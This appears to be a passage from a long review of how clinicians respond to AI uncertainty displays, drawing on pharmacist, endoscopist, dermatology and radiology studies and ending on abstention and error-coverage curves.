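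Exaggeration could be dangerous in the chest-pain case. Suppose the true probability of a heart attack is 80%. With the settings above, the tool would display 92%, which is over the doctor's 90% threshold for giving blood thinners immediately. If it displayed 80%, she would order a scan instead. The volunteers chose between only two answers and faced no such threshold.

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their display can mislead users and say the method is not ready for practical use. They did not test experts, or whether people would adapt after seeing confident advice turn out to be wrong. Users might also discount the figures if they learned that someone had altered them. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people who had support for judging the AI's calibration rated their trust in an underconfident AI's accuracy at 4.42 on average,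 compared with 4.99 for people without it. The support made no significant difference when the AI was well calibrated.

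## A trial of an uncertainty display with pharmacists

A pharmacist who doubts a filled prescription can send it back for another check, an option most of the online volunteers did not have. Between January and May 2023, researchers at the University of Michigan tested an uncertainty display with 30 licensed US pharmacists who were checking filled prescriptions. They described this one experiment in three papers in early 2025, one on eye movements, one on trust, and one on accuracy and speed.

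In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had pharmacists check that filled bottles contained the prescribed drug, a task that takes up between a third and a half of many pharmacists' working time. Each pharmacist compared 200 photographs of filled bottles with reference images of the right drug, and accepted or rejected each one. They had help from an AI for one block of 100 bottles but not for the other, with the order of the two blocks chosen at random.

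### What the pharmacists saw

The AI identified the pills in the photograph and compared them with the prescription. If everything matched, the screen showed four green ticks, for imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet). A red cross beside any of the four meant the pharmacist should reject the bottle. Fifteen pharmacists saw only these ticks and crosses, while the other 15 also saw a histogram of 50 predictions produced by dropout sampling.

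Each prediction was a probability. The histogram was a single green bar if all 50 were close to 100%, but spread out into bars of several colours if they ranged from, say, 20% to 90%. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) describes the probabilities as the model's confidence in its identification of the pill, but the eye-movement paper describes them as the chance that the identified pill matched the prescription.

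Doubt about which drug is in a bottle is different from doubt about whether to reject it. If the model splits its probability between two drugs and the doctor prescribed neither, the pharmacist should certainly reject the bottle. But the histogram would be spread out, which might lead the pharmacist to distrust good advice.

The researchers chose the photographs to include plenty of errors. Every block of 100 with AI help had the same mix:

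| | AI advises accepting | AI advises rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle holds the right drug | 60 | 16 (false alarms) |
| Bottle holds the wrong drug | 2 (missed errors) | 22 |

The advice was therefore right for 82 bottles. The papers also report that the model identified the pill correctly 79% of the time. In three of the 22 correct rejections, it mistook one wrong drug for another, but its advice was still right.

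### Errors caught and good bottles rejected

The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision. The figures without AI cover either all bottles with the wrong drug or all bottles with the right one, because there was no advice to group the bottles by.

| | Bottles per 100 | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
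| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI advises accepting | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Pharmacists with the histogram did better than those with plain advice in three of the four rows, but were less accurate overall because the remaining row covers 60 of the 100 bottles. Multiplying the percentages by the number of bottles gives the trade-off:

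| Per 100 bottles | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drugs caught, out of 24 | 19.49 | 21.73 | 22.81 |
| Right drugs rejected, out of 76 | 4.10 | 3.49 | 5.75 |

Compared with plain advice, the histogram led pharmacists to catch about 1.1 more misfilled bottles and reject about 2.3 more correct ones. Over-reliance fell from about 19% to 14% of the AI's wrong recommendations, while under-reliance rose from about 2.8% to 5.4% of its right ones. The rise in under-reliance was smaller in percentage points but affected more bottles, because the AI was right far more often than wrong.

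Missing a wrong drug is worse than rejecting a right one, because a patient who takes the wrong drug may end up in hospital, whereas a needless rejection usually leads to a second check. With the trial's mix of bottles, the histogram is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 2.1 times as harmful as a needless rejection. Lester and colleagues prefer the histogram for roughly this reason, and for that mix they seem to be right.

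But nearly a quarter of the bottles in the trial held the wrong drug. Suppose that only 1% did and that the AI's advice was always right. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, a pharmacy filling about 1,200 prescriptions a week would catch one more wrong drug every two weeks with the histogram, but reject about 60 more correct bottles every week. The histogram would be worthwhile only if a missed error was well over 100 times as harmful as a needless rejection. That may be true of a dangerous drug, but probably not of every prescription. Pharmacists might reject fewer correct bottles once they learned how rare errors were.

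The two groups differed overall by about 18 correct decisions, out of 1,500 in each group, which could be due to chance. The difference was much larger for correct bottles that the AI approved, where pharmacists rejected about 53 of 900 with the histogram and about 7 of 900 without it. But one or two very cautious people among the 15 could account for many of the 53. Every pharmacist also worked without AI, and those results could have shown whether the histogram group was already more cautious, but the published figures combine the two groups.

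### The reported protection against wrong approvals

The trial provides very weak evidence that the histogram protected pharmacists when the AI approved a misfilled bottle. Lester and colleagues conclude that it did, because the histogram group made the correct decision 83.3% of the time, against 76.7% in the comparison group. But there were only two such bottles, so each group of 15 made 30 decisions about them, and the difference is 25 correct decisions against 23. At the unaided rate of 81.2%, pharmacists would have got about 24 right.

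The histogram also seems unlikely to have warned the pharmacists about these wrong approvals, since Kim and colleagues report that it showed high certainty for them. This is the same problem as the 94% shown for a heart attack when the patient has a torn aorta. If the display did contribute to the 25 correct decisions, it probably did so by making pharmacists more careful in general.

The needless rejections also seem to come from general caution. The histogram was a solid green bar for every correct bottle that the AI approved, yet pharmacists who saw it rejected far more of these bottles than pharmacists who saw only the ticks. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram reminded pharmacists that the AI could be wrong. They add that it made pharmacists more likely to reject a bottle whatever the AI advised, but their figures contradict this for false alarms. In those cases, pharmacists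 wrongly rejected 13.8% of the bottles with the histogram and 18.8% without it.

The results varied with the AI's advice. When the AI recommended rejecting a bottle, pharmacists with the histogram did better on both good and bad bottles, making about 1.7 more right decisions per 38. When it recommended accepting, they made about 2.9 more mistakes per 62. It might therefore be best for a pharmacy to show the histogram only when the AI recommends rejecting. The trial didn't test this, and pharmacists might come to assume that a missing histogram meant the AI was certain.

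### Trust fell after some correct advice

After deciding on each bottle with AI help, pharmacists learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. By the end of the block, those with the histogram trusted the AI more. The difference was significant in a one-sided test for an increase (P = 0.04), but the usual two-sided test would give a P value of about 0.07. Average trust over the whole block was 76.9 with the histogram and 70.3 without it, but this difference was not significant. The trade publication Drug Topics (2026) overstates these results when it reports that uncertainty information significantly enhances pharmacists' trust.

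The changes from one bottle to the next are more informative:

| What the AI did | Trust with plain advice | Trust with histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the right drug | Rose | Rose more |
| Approved the wrong drug | Fell | Fell more |
| Rejected the wrong drug | Rose | Fell |
| Rejected the right drug | Fell | Fell by a similar amount |

The larger fall in trust after a wrong approval makes sense, because the histogram had made the AI look certain, and a mistake made with high confidence is a worse sign than one made with low confidence. The fall after a correct rejection is stranger, because the pharmacists had just learned that the bottle held the wrong drug, as the AI had indicated.

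Kim and colleagues attribute the fall in trust to the histogram's appearance, since it was spread out for 16 of the 22 correct rejections. One pharmacist said that seeing red in the plot "made me double check and decreased my confidence for sure". But pharmacists with the histogram rejected 96.1% of these bottles, more than in either of the other conditions. Their trust fell in the same cases where they used the advice very well. A hospital that judged the display by trust ratings would therefore have counted these cases against it, and a developer who wanted high ratings would have a reason to hide the model's uncertainty.

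With the histogram, each trust rating also depended less on earlier ratings. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that pharmacists paid more attention to the current bottle and less to the AI's past record. This is probably the trust result closest to what an uncertainty display is supposed to achieve.

### Longer looks and faster decisions

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the pharmacists' webcams to record where they looked. The table gives the median number of seconds per bottle they spent looking at each part of the screen.

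| | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the filled bottle | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Reference image | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Ticks and crosses | – | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Histogram | – | – | 0.27 |

Pharmacists with the histogram looked at the filled bottle for longer than those with plain advice, and the difference was statistically significant. They also looked at it more often, 5.1 times on average compared with 4.3. Time spent on the original evidence is one measure of active scepticism, so this slightly favours the histogram.

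Yet these pharmacists also decided faster on average than those with plain advice for all four kinds of bottle, by 0.3 to 1.9 seconds. Their average times ranged from 4.8 to 7.6 seconds, compared with 5.1 to 9.3 seconds for the plain-advice group. Both groups took longest over false alarms.

The two results are compatible because the gaze data cover only part of each decision. The medians in the table add up to about 1.9 seconds with the histogram and 1.6 seconds without it, far less than the average decision took. The gaze times leave out the eyes' jumps between areas and any time spent on the prescription text or the buttons. A pharmacist could therefore look at the pills for an extra 0.12 seconds and still save a second elsewhere.

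Differences in the analysis may also have contributed. Tsai and colleagues removed checks with unusually long gaze times, which left about 92% of the checks made with AI help, and then compared median gaze times. Lester and colleagues compared average decision times. A few long hesitations by pharmacists with plain advice could have raised their average decision time considerably while hardly changing their median gaze time.

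The order in which pharmacists looked at the screen may explain the difference in time. In half of the checks with the histogram, they looked at it last before deciding. Including the ticks and crosses, they looked last at the AI's output in 65% of these checks, compared with 32% of checks with plain advice. A green bar may have let pharmacists stop looking sooner, and one of them said that an all-green plot made deciding easier. Stopping sooner would save time on most bottles, but pharmacists would also accept a wrong drug faster when the histogram looked certain.

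Age is another possible explanation. Pharmacists in the histogram group were 35.7 years old on average, compared with 43.1 in the other group, and only one had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five. Younger people may respond faster on a computer.

Pharmacists in both groups looked at the filled bottle for longer when the AI's advice was wrong (a median of 1.30 seconds) than when it was right (0.81 seconds). They may have been responding to the warning rather than noticing a mistake, because 16 of the 18 wrong recommendations were false alarms, which showed a red cross for a correctly filled bottle. We can therefore learn little from this about how they responded to wrong approvals, which came with four green ticks.

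The team's papers make opposite recommendations. Tsai and colleagues treat the longer looks as a mental burden and favour the plain display, while Lester and colleagues favour the histogram because pharmacists caught more misfilled bottles with it. Pharmacists also rejected more good bottles with the histogram, so the accuracy results fit a mixture of confusion and careful checking.

### What would differ in a working pharmacy

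The model normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly. The researchers lowered this to 79% by choosing more photographs it had got wrong, because they would otherwise have needed many more checks to observe enough errors. The pharmacists therefore saw a misidentified pill in about one in five bottles, rather than the usual one in 65. At the usual rate, they might stop looking at the histogram, or find a rare error more shocking and lose more trust.

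The feedback after every bottle was just as artificial. It gave pharmacists 100 chances to learn what a green bar or a spread-out plot meant, and one said their trust grew quickly as they saw more examples. In practice, a pharmacist who sends out the wrong drug may never hear about it. The feedback probably made the histogram look more useful than it would be in a real pharmacy, though some untrained users might respond to the histogram with even more caution.

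Comparisons with unaided work are weaker than comparisons between the two displays, because the unaided block used different photographs. The photographs also came in a fixed order within each block, so a run of easy or difficult bottles could have affected everyone in the same way. The pharmacists had no other tasks, whereas in a pharmacy they would also check doses, directions and drug interactions.

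The team registered the trial only after it was over. Syfrah's *NCT06795477* (2025), a copy of the registry record, shows that the trial was completed in May 2023 and first submitted for registration in January 2025, ten days before the eye-movement paper appeared. It lists gaze, accuracy and changes in trust as primary outcomes. Because the researchers already had the data by then, readers can't tell from the record which outcomes they had planned to emphasise.

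### When the advice should appear

The team's next experiment changed the timing of the advice and left out the histogram. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) had 50 pharmacists complete three blocks of 100 checks between April and December 2024. In one block, the ticks and crosses were visible from the start. In another, the pharmacist decided first, and the AI's advice interrupted only if it differed from that decision. The third block had no AI. The model was again right about 79% of the time.

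Trust changed most when the AI interrupted to disagree, by an average of 15.8 points up or down. The average change was 6.1 points when the advice was visible from the start and 2.8 when the AI stayed silent because it agreed. Much of this difference probably arose because most of the interruptions were wrong (837 of the 1,031 analysed). Pharmacists are usually right on their own, so if an AI makes many errors, most of its disagreements with them will be its own mistakes.

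The timing of the AI's advice had its clearest effect on false alarms. Trust fell by 18.1 points when the AI wrongly challenged a pharmacist who had accepted the right drug, compared with 16.0 points when the same kind of mistake was visible from the start. When the pharmacist had also wrongly rejected the bottle, so the AI gave no advice, trust fell by 10.8 points. The paper's summary table lists 76 false alarms with advice from the start, but the design implies about 800, so the rows for false alarms and missed errors may be swapped.

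Having clinicians decide first is a common proposal for reducing automation bias, but this experiment suggests that it has a drawback when the AI raises many false alarms. Kim and colleagues propose holding back interruptions when the model's confidence is low. This would use the model's uncertainty without asking pharmacists to interpret a histogram, but it would help only if the model were less confident in its false alarms than in its correct warnings.

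Earlier studies cited in the paper had conflicting results on whether clinicians perform better with late advice. In one, physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own first judgement. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice from the start, and rarely changed their minds when it came later. Syfrah's *NCT06245044* (2024), a copy of the follow-up's registry record, lists accuracy and reaction time among the primary outcomes, but the 2026 paper analyses only trust. A pharmacist who resents a false alarm may still catch the next wrong drug, so trust ratings can't show whether late advice helps pharmacists catch more errors.

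## Experiments with doctors and radiographers

Pharmacists who saw a histogram caught more misfilled bottles but also rejected more correct ones, which we know only because the researchers counted both. Studies of other clinicians rarely count both. Some report how often doctors followed the AI without separating right advice from wrong. Several displayed the AI's certainty together with an explanation, so we can't tell from their results which of the two mattered. But we can sometimes use the published totals to estimate roughly what happened when the AI was wrong.

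### A confidence score for polyps

An endoscopist who finds a small polyp during a colonoscopy has to judge by eye whether it is harmless or could turn into cancer. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) software gives a second opinion. In *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2024), 23 endoscopists diagnosed 60 polyps, first unaided and then with a CADx prediction of "benign" or "premalignant". The prediction appeared either on its own or with a calibrated score from 0 to 100. Laboratory examination of the tissue established the correct diagnosis.

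The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6%. They initially disagreed with the software 501 times and adopted its prediction in 183 of those cases (36.5%). The score made them less willing to adopt its predictions, except when the score was above 60.

The study's abstract gives this drop for right and wrong predictions combined, so the drop alone doesn't show whether the score helped. The abstract also reports that endoscopists responded appropriately in 244 disagreements (48.7%), by adopting a right prediction or rejecting a wrong one. The other figures can be estimated by assuming that every endoscopist judged all 60 polyps and changed a diagnosis only to adopt the software's. A rise of 7.3 points over 1,380 diagnoses would be about 101 more right answers, so about 142 of the 183 adopted predictions would have been right and 41 wrong.

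| Estimated disagreements | Endoscopist adopted the prediction | Endoscopist rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 142 | 216 |
| Prediction wrong | 41 | 102 |

On these estimates, endoscopists followed about 29% of the wrong predictions they disagreed with and rejected about 60% of the right ones. The researchers conclude that appropriate trust was common, but endoscopists who accepted the AI's prediction in every disagreement would have responded appropriately about 71% of the time. The larger problem was therefore under-reliance. If the score reduced the adoption of right and wrong predictions by the same proportion, it stopped endoscopists from adopting three or four right predictions for every wrong one. It could have helped only if it mostly reduced the adoption of wrong predictions.

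The scale was also confusing because it combined the diagnosis with the software's confidence. A score of 0 meant a benign prediction and 100 a premalignant one, so confidence was lowest at 50 and equally high at 5 and 95. An endoscopist who read the score as confidence alone would have mistaken a 5, a highly confident benign prediction, for a very doubtful one.

The results fit this misreading. In *Improving optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Van der Zander (2025) concludes that the score increased trust only when it was high, indicating that a polyp was almost certainly premalignant. But endoscopists may have been more willing to accept a warning than a reassurance, because leaving a premalignant polyp in place is worse than removing a harmless one. Testing a display that read "benign, 95% sure" would help distinguish these explanations.

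The endoscopists had to use the software for half the polyps and could choose whether to use it for the other half. They adopted its predictions most often when they could choose and saw no score. They may have asked for help mainly when they were already unsure, which would make them easier to persuade. *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* describes a similar pattern in an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, where endoscopists relied more on the AI when they lacked confidence themselves and the AI seemed confident. They judged its confidence by whether its label stayed the same as they moved the camera around the polyp, rather than from a number. This pattern of reliance is closer to what an uncertainty display should achieve, but it doesn't show how often the endoscopists followed the AI when it was confident and wrong.

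### Certainty shown with an explanation

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in close-up photographs. The clinicians worked without AI in the first phase and saw the AI's diagnoses in the second. In the third, they saw the same diagnoses with the AI's certainty and an explanation that named suspicious features, such as grey patterns, and marked them on the image. Each clinician judged about 15 images in each of the last two phases.

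| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis, explanation and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI, all images | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Clinicians' own confidence, AI confident | – | 7.54 | 7.82 |
| Clinicians' own confidence, AI uncertain | – | 7.47 | 7.69 |
| Trust in the AI, AI confident | – | 6.74 | 6.95 |
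| Trust in the AI, AI uncertain | – | 6.67 | 6.96 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on moles, did not rise significantly between the second and third phases.

Clinicians trusted the AI equally whether or not it was uncertain, although the certainty display was meant to lower their trust when it was. Their confidence in their own diagnoses was 0.13 points lower when the AI was uncertain, a statistically significant difference. But there was already a 0.07-point difference in the second phase, when they couldn't see the AI's certainty, probably because images that are hard for the model are slightly harder for people too. The display therefore accounts for at most 0.06 points.

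Clinicians' trust in the AI depended far more on whether they agreed with its diagnosis. They rated their trust at 7.55 on average when they agreed and 4.80 when they didn't.

Clinicians showed no sign of relying less on the AI where it was wrong. Their agreement with its errors rose by 4.8 points, although this could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). Agreement over all images rose by only 2.4 points, so it probably rose by even less where the AI was right. The explanations may have outweighed the stated uncertainty, because a list of melanoma features gives reasons to believe the diagnosis even with "uncertain" beside it. Practice may also have contributed, since clinicians always saw the explained version last.

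*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with four radiologists in Munich. They classified 200 breast lesions as benign or malignant, all from BI-RADS 4, the category for lesions suspicious enough to need a biopsy. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced a neural network, followed by the network's prediction and a percentage for its certainty. They could change their answer after each step.

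The heatmap alone made no significant difference, and more than half of the changes it prompted were wrong. When the radiologists also saw the network's prediction and certainty, their average accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 75.0% without AI. The network's own accuracy was about 73%, so always following it would have made the radiologists slightly less accurate. When it disagreed with them, it must have been wrong slightly more than half the time, yet 64% of the changes they made were right, so they were somewhat selective about which advice they took.

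This result is hopeful, but the radiologists' own expertise may explain it, because no group saw the prediction without its certainty. All four radiologists said the certainty affected how willing they were to change an answer. A certainty of 70% to 80% with a plausible heatmap was enough to make them reconsider. But the certainty was the network's raw output, and Jungmann and colleagues did not check its calibration, so a radiologist who reconsiders at 75% may have much weaker evidence than she thinks.

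The radiologists were also inconsistent without any help. Before seeing the AI's output, they had classified the same images twice, six weeks apart. Their agreement with themselves was between 0.31 and 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With benign and malignant lesions in nearly equal numbers, that means each radiologist gave a different answer the second time for roughly 40 to 70 of the 200 images, whereas the AI led each of them to change only about 21 answers.

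Expert users may change their minds even less. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 12 British radiographers trained to write diagnostic reports. Each examined 18 sets of arm, hand or shoulder X-rays, then saw heatmaps and finally the AI's verdict of "pathology" or "no pathology", with no measure of its confidence. In 2 of the 216 decisions, they said they would change their diagnosis, and in 35 they said they might.

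The radiographers completely disagreed with the AI's verdict in only 23 decisions, so they had few occasions to switch. The study also treated their majority diagnosis as the correct answer, so it can't show whether they were right not to switch. They trusted the AI more when they agreed with it, but their trust barely correlated with their willingness to switch. Clinicians like these rarely rely on AI too much, so showing them its uncertainty can do little to reduce over-reliance. They might benefit more from seeing that the AI is highly confident in the few cases they ought to reconsider.

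### A map of where the AI is unsure

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline infected tissue on MRI scans, which helps surgeons plan how much to remove. They estimated the uncertainty at each pixel with dropout sampling, the method used for the pharmacists' histogram, and displayed it as a coloured map over the scan. These estimates were a useful guide to the model's errors. On 50 scans from two other hospitals, the model misclassified 2.1% of pixels in the third of scans with the lowest uncertainty and 18.4% in the third with the highest.

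Nine physicians then reviewed 30 of the scans, 15 with the outline alone and 15 with the map as well.

| | Outline only | Outline and uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outline, 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline, 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

Duan and colleagues treat the rise in trust as a benefit, but a useful map should lower trust in poor outlines, and they had deliberately chosen ten scans with poor outlines, ten with average ones and ten with good ones. Average trust would still have risen by 0.6 points if trust had fallen by 0.6 for the poor outlines and risen by 1.2 for the rest. We can't tell from the published averages whether this happened. The physicians also rated the outlines as better when they saw the map, although it didn't change the outlines, which suggests that the map made the AI seem more competent in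 general.

The time saved is just as ambiguous. The map may have helped physicians find the doubtful areas faster, or it may have led them to skip checking the rest. It flagged the faulty area in four of the five outlines that were obvious failures, so a physician who checked only the flagged areas would have missed the fifth. This result tests only the map, because the researchers did not measure whether physicians noticed or corrected the faults.

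Trust rose by 0.9 points among junior doctors and by 0.4 among the most senior. There were only three physicians at each level, so the gap may reflect differences between individuals. If the gap is real, the map raised trust most among the doctors least able to spot failures it did not flag.

### How radiologists weigh a probability

Doctors may also misuse a probability they have understood. In a much larger experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions as probabilities, such as the chance of pneumonia. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient that the AI lacked did.

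Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as statistically independent of their own reading. An invented example shows why the second is a mistake. Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia. From the X-ray alone, a radiologist puts the chance for one patient at 50%, and so does the AI. In terms of odds, both have moved from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 1, so each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 4. She can combine the two as follows:

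ln(final odds) = ln(initial odds) + ln(4) + *w* × ln(4)

Here *w* is the weight she gives to the AI's evidence.

| What the AI's evidence adds | Right weight *w* | Final odds | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is entirely separate from hers | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Half of it is new | 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| It comes from the same shadow she saw | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The radiologist and the AI have looked at the same X-ray, so their evidence usually overlaps. If both noticed the same shadow and she treats the AI's opinion as independent, she counts that shadow twice and becomes too sure. But if the AI also found a second shadow that she missed, giving its opinion too little weight leaves her too doubtful. These opposite errors won't cancel out in every case, because the right weight depends on what she has already seen. A percentage on the screen doesn't show her how much of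 the AI's evidence is new to her, but a mark on the second shadow might.

The experiment did not compare a probability with a bare answer, so it does not directly test an uncertainty display. It does show that even the most informative kind of display may not help on average. It also suggests that greater general doubt about the AI would have made these radiologists perform worse, since they already gave it too little weight, a tendency economists call automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, compares its results with data from the same radiologists and again finds automation neglect.

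Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, cases are usually best given to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

These results seem to conflict with the strong automation bias in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. The difference may be partly because the endoscopists, the Munich radiologists and the British radiographers all committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's.

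### Written explanations for physicians and lay people

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model or examples of similar images. Both groups did the same kind of task, so their responses can be compared.

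Lay people relied more on the AI when they saw the written explanations, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than with the other kinds of help. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% when they saw only the prediction. They also often became more confident in wrong answers.

Physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with the explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. But with the explanations, their confidence more closely matched whether they were correct, even though the AI had not displayed a probability.

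The physicians judged their own uncertainty better, but this could do little for their accuracy because they had only an image to work from. It might help more on a ward, where they could order more tests. The result also makes it risky to predict doctors' behaviour from experiments with online volunteers, at least when the AI explains its answers. A physician can check the stated reasons against what she knows about skin disease, whereas a lay person can judge little more than whether they sound plausible.

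### What short studies miss

Clinicians in the melanoma study saw the AI's certainty about 15 times, and physicians in the tuberculosis study saw the uncertainty map 15 times. A doctor with a similar display at work could see it that often in a single shift. Over months, she might stop noticing it, come to depend on it, or learn what its colours mean.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define such changes precisely in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They imagine the same doctor facing the same case after different histories with the tool. In this example, the case is her 500th and the percentages are invented.

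| History with the tool | Chance that she decides correctly |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 75% |
| Has it for the first time on this case | 82% |
| Has had it for every case, including this one | 78% |
| Had it for every earlier case, but not this one | 72% |

The immediate effect is the change from the first row to the second, a gain of 7 points. The habituation effect is the change from the second row to the third, a loss of 4 points. Their sum is the global effect, a gain of 3 points, which is what a hospital would get if everyone used the tool all the time. The skilling effect is the change from the first row to the fourth, here a loss of 3 points because the doctor has become worse at working alone.

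A study with 15 cases mostly measures the immediate effect. In this example, it would more than double the benefit the hospital could expect.

Uncertainty displays could become more or less useful over time. Wang and Baiocchi model three patterns, each of which could plausibly occur in the emergency department. A doctor who orders several scans after amber lights and finds only heart attacks may start to ignore amber, which is alert fatigue. If green lights have been right for months, she may stop reading the heart tracing, which is growing automation bias. But if she regularly learns what happened to her patients, which doctors often don't, she may discover how often a 55% suggestion is wrong and respond to it more sensibly.

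Of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 149 of them medical, only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour. When a trial switches the tool on and off at random from case to case, using it for some patients may change how a doctor treats the others, so her unaided decisions may not show how she would have worked if she had never used it. Trials that give the tool to some doctors and not others avoid this problem, but they can't separate the tool's immediate effect from the effect of doctors getting used to it.

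Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some doctors always have the tool, some never have it, and others gain or lose it on staggered dates. On any given date, researchers can compare new users, experienced users, former users and people who have never used it. The same design would suit an uncertainty display if every doctor had the AI's advice throughout and only access to the display varied.

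Long observation without random assignment is a poor substitute for an experiment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined routine reading of scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. The 187 radiologists who worked with the AI agreed with 84.1% of its positive findings and 97.2% of its negative ones. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in only about 12% of scans on average, so two competent readers working independently would also agree on most of the negative ones. The high agreement on negative findings therefore does not by itself show deference to the AI. To measure reliance, researchers need to know what the radiologists would have decided alone.

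The 12% also indicates a difference between reader studies and ordinary work. Half the lesions in the Munich study were malignant, so its results, like those of the pharmacist trial, may not apply to work in which problems are rare.

### A trial that isolates the probability

A trial in Shanghai plans to randomise 363 endoscopists into three groups, according to *Impact of CADx on Endoscopists' Histologic Characterization of Diminutive Colorectal Polyps*, its ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry (NCT07389759). One group works without AI, another sees the software's prediction, and the third sees the same prediction with its probability. Comparing the last two groups should show the effect of the probability alone, and most of these studies lack that comparison.

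The trial began on 3 January 2026 at Ruijin Hospital, according to a copy of the registry record from Syfrah (2026). The researchers submitted it for registration 26 days later. In April, the record listed the trial as active but no longer recruiting, with completion due on 30 April, and gave no results. The record describes diagnosis during colonoscopy, but many of the 363 endoscopists may be judging recordings, because a single site is unlikely to have that many and the outcomes cover only 14 days. If so, the trial would be another short reader study, although a large and well-controlled one.

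Its two main outcomes are the shares of endoscopists who meet each of two standards for polyps of 5 mm or less. The first standard would allow them to remove a polyp and discard it without laboratory tests. It requires them to recommend the right interval until the next colonoscopy for at least 90% of patients. The second would allow them to leave a harmless-looking polyp near the end of the bowel in place. It requires them to be right at least 90% of the time when they are highly confident that such a polyp is harmless.

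The second outcome is a reasonable test of whether the probability makes endoscopists doubt the right cases. Suppose an endoscopist is highly confident that 100 polyps are harmless, but 12 are not. She is right on 88% and fails. If the display makes her doubt 20 of them at random, she is still right on roughly 88% of the remaining 80. But if those 20 include six of the 12 dangerous polyps, she is right on 74 of the remaining 80, or 92.5%, and passes.

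She would also have doubted the software's predictions for 14 harmless polyps, which this standard doesn't count. Many of those patients might have a polyp removed unnecessarily. Neither main outcome separates the software's right predictions from its wrong ones. Unless the researchers also publish how often endoscopists followed each kind, the trial can't show whether the probability reduces over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

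## Holding back uncertain predictions instead of displaying them

Some developers withhold a prediction when the model's confidence is low, rather than showing it with a warning, because an endoscopist can't follow a wrong prediction or reject a right one if she never sees it. Researchers call this abstention, or deferral when the tool passes the case to a human. For the man with chest pain, the tool would not display a prediction of 55%, and his doctor would have to make the diagnosis herself.

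The argument for having a tool abstain when it is uncertain is that people follow doubtful advice even when it comes with an accurate warning, as the online fact-checkers did in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. An ideal doctor would gain nothing from abstention, because she could ignore the uncertain predictions herself. A hospital could let an abstaining tool advise doctors on the cases it answers, or let it decide those cases alone and send doctors only the rest.

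### Error against coverage

An abstaining tool's coverage is the share of cases it answers. For a threshold *t*:

Coverage = cases with confidence of at least *t* / all cases

Error = wrong answers among those cases / cases with confidence of at least *t*

The developer calculates both for every possible threshold and plots one against the other. Here are four points on such a curve, for an invented tool and 100 patients:

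| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Error | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15 | 15.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 85% | 9 | 10.6% | 9 |
| 80% | 70% | 5 | 7.1% | 20 |
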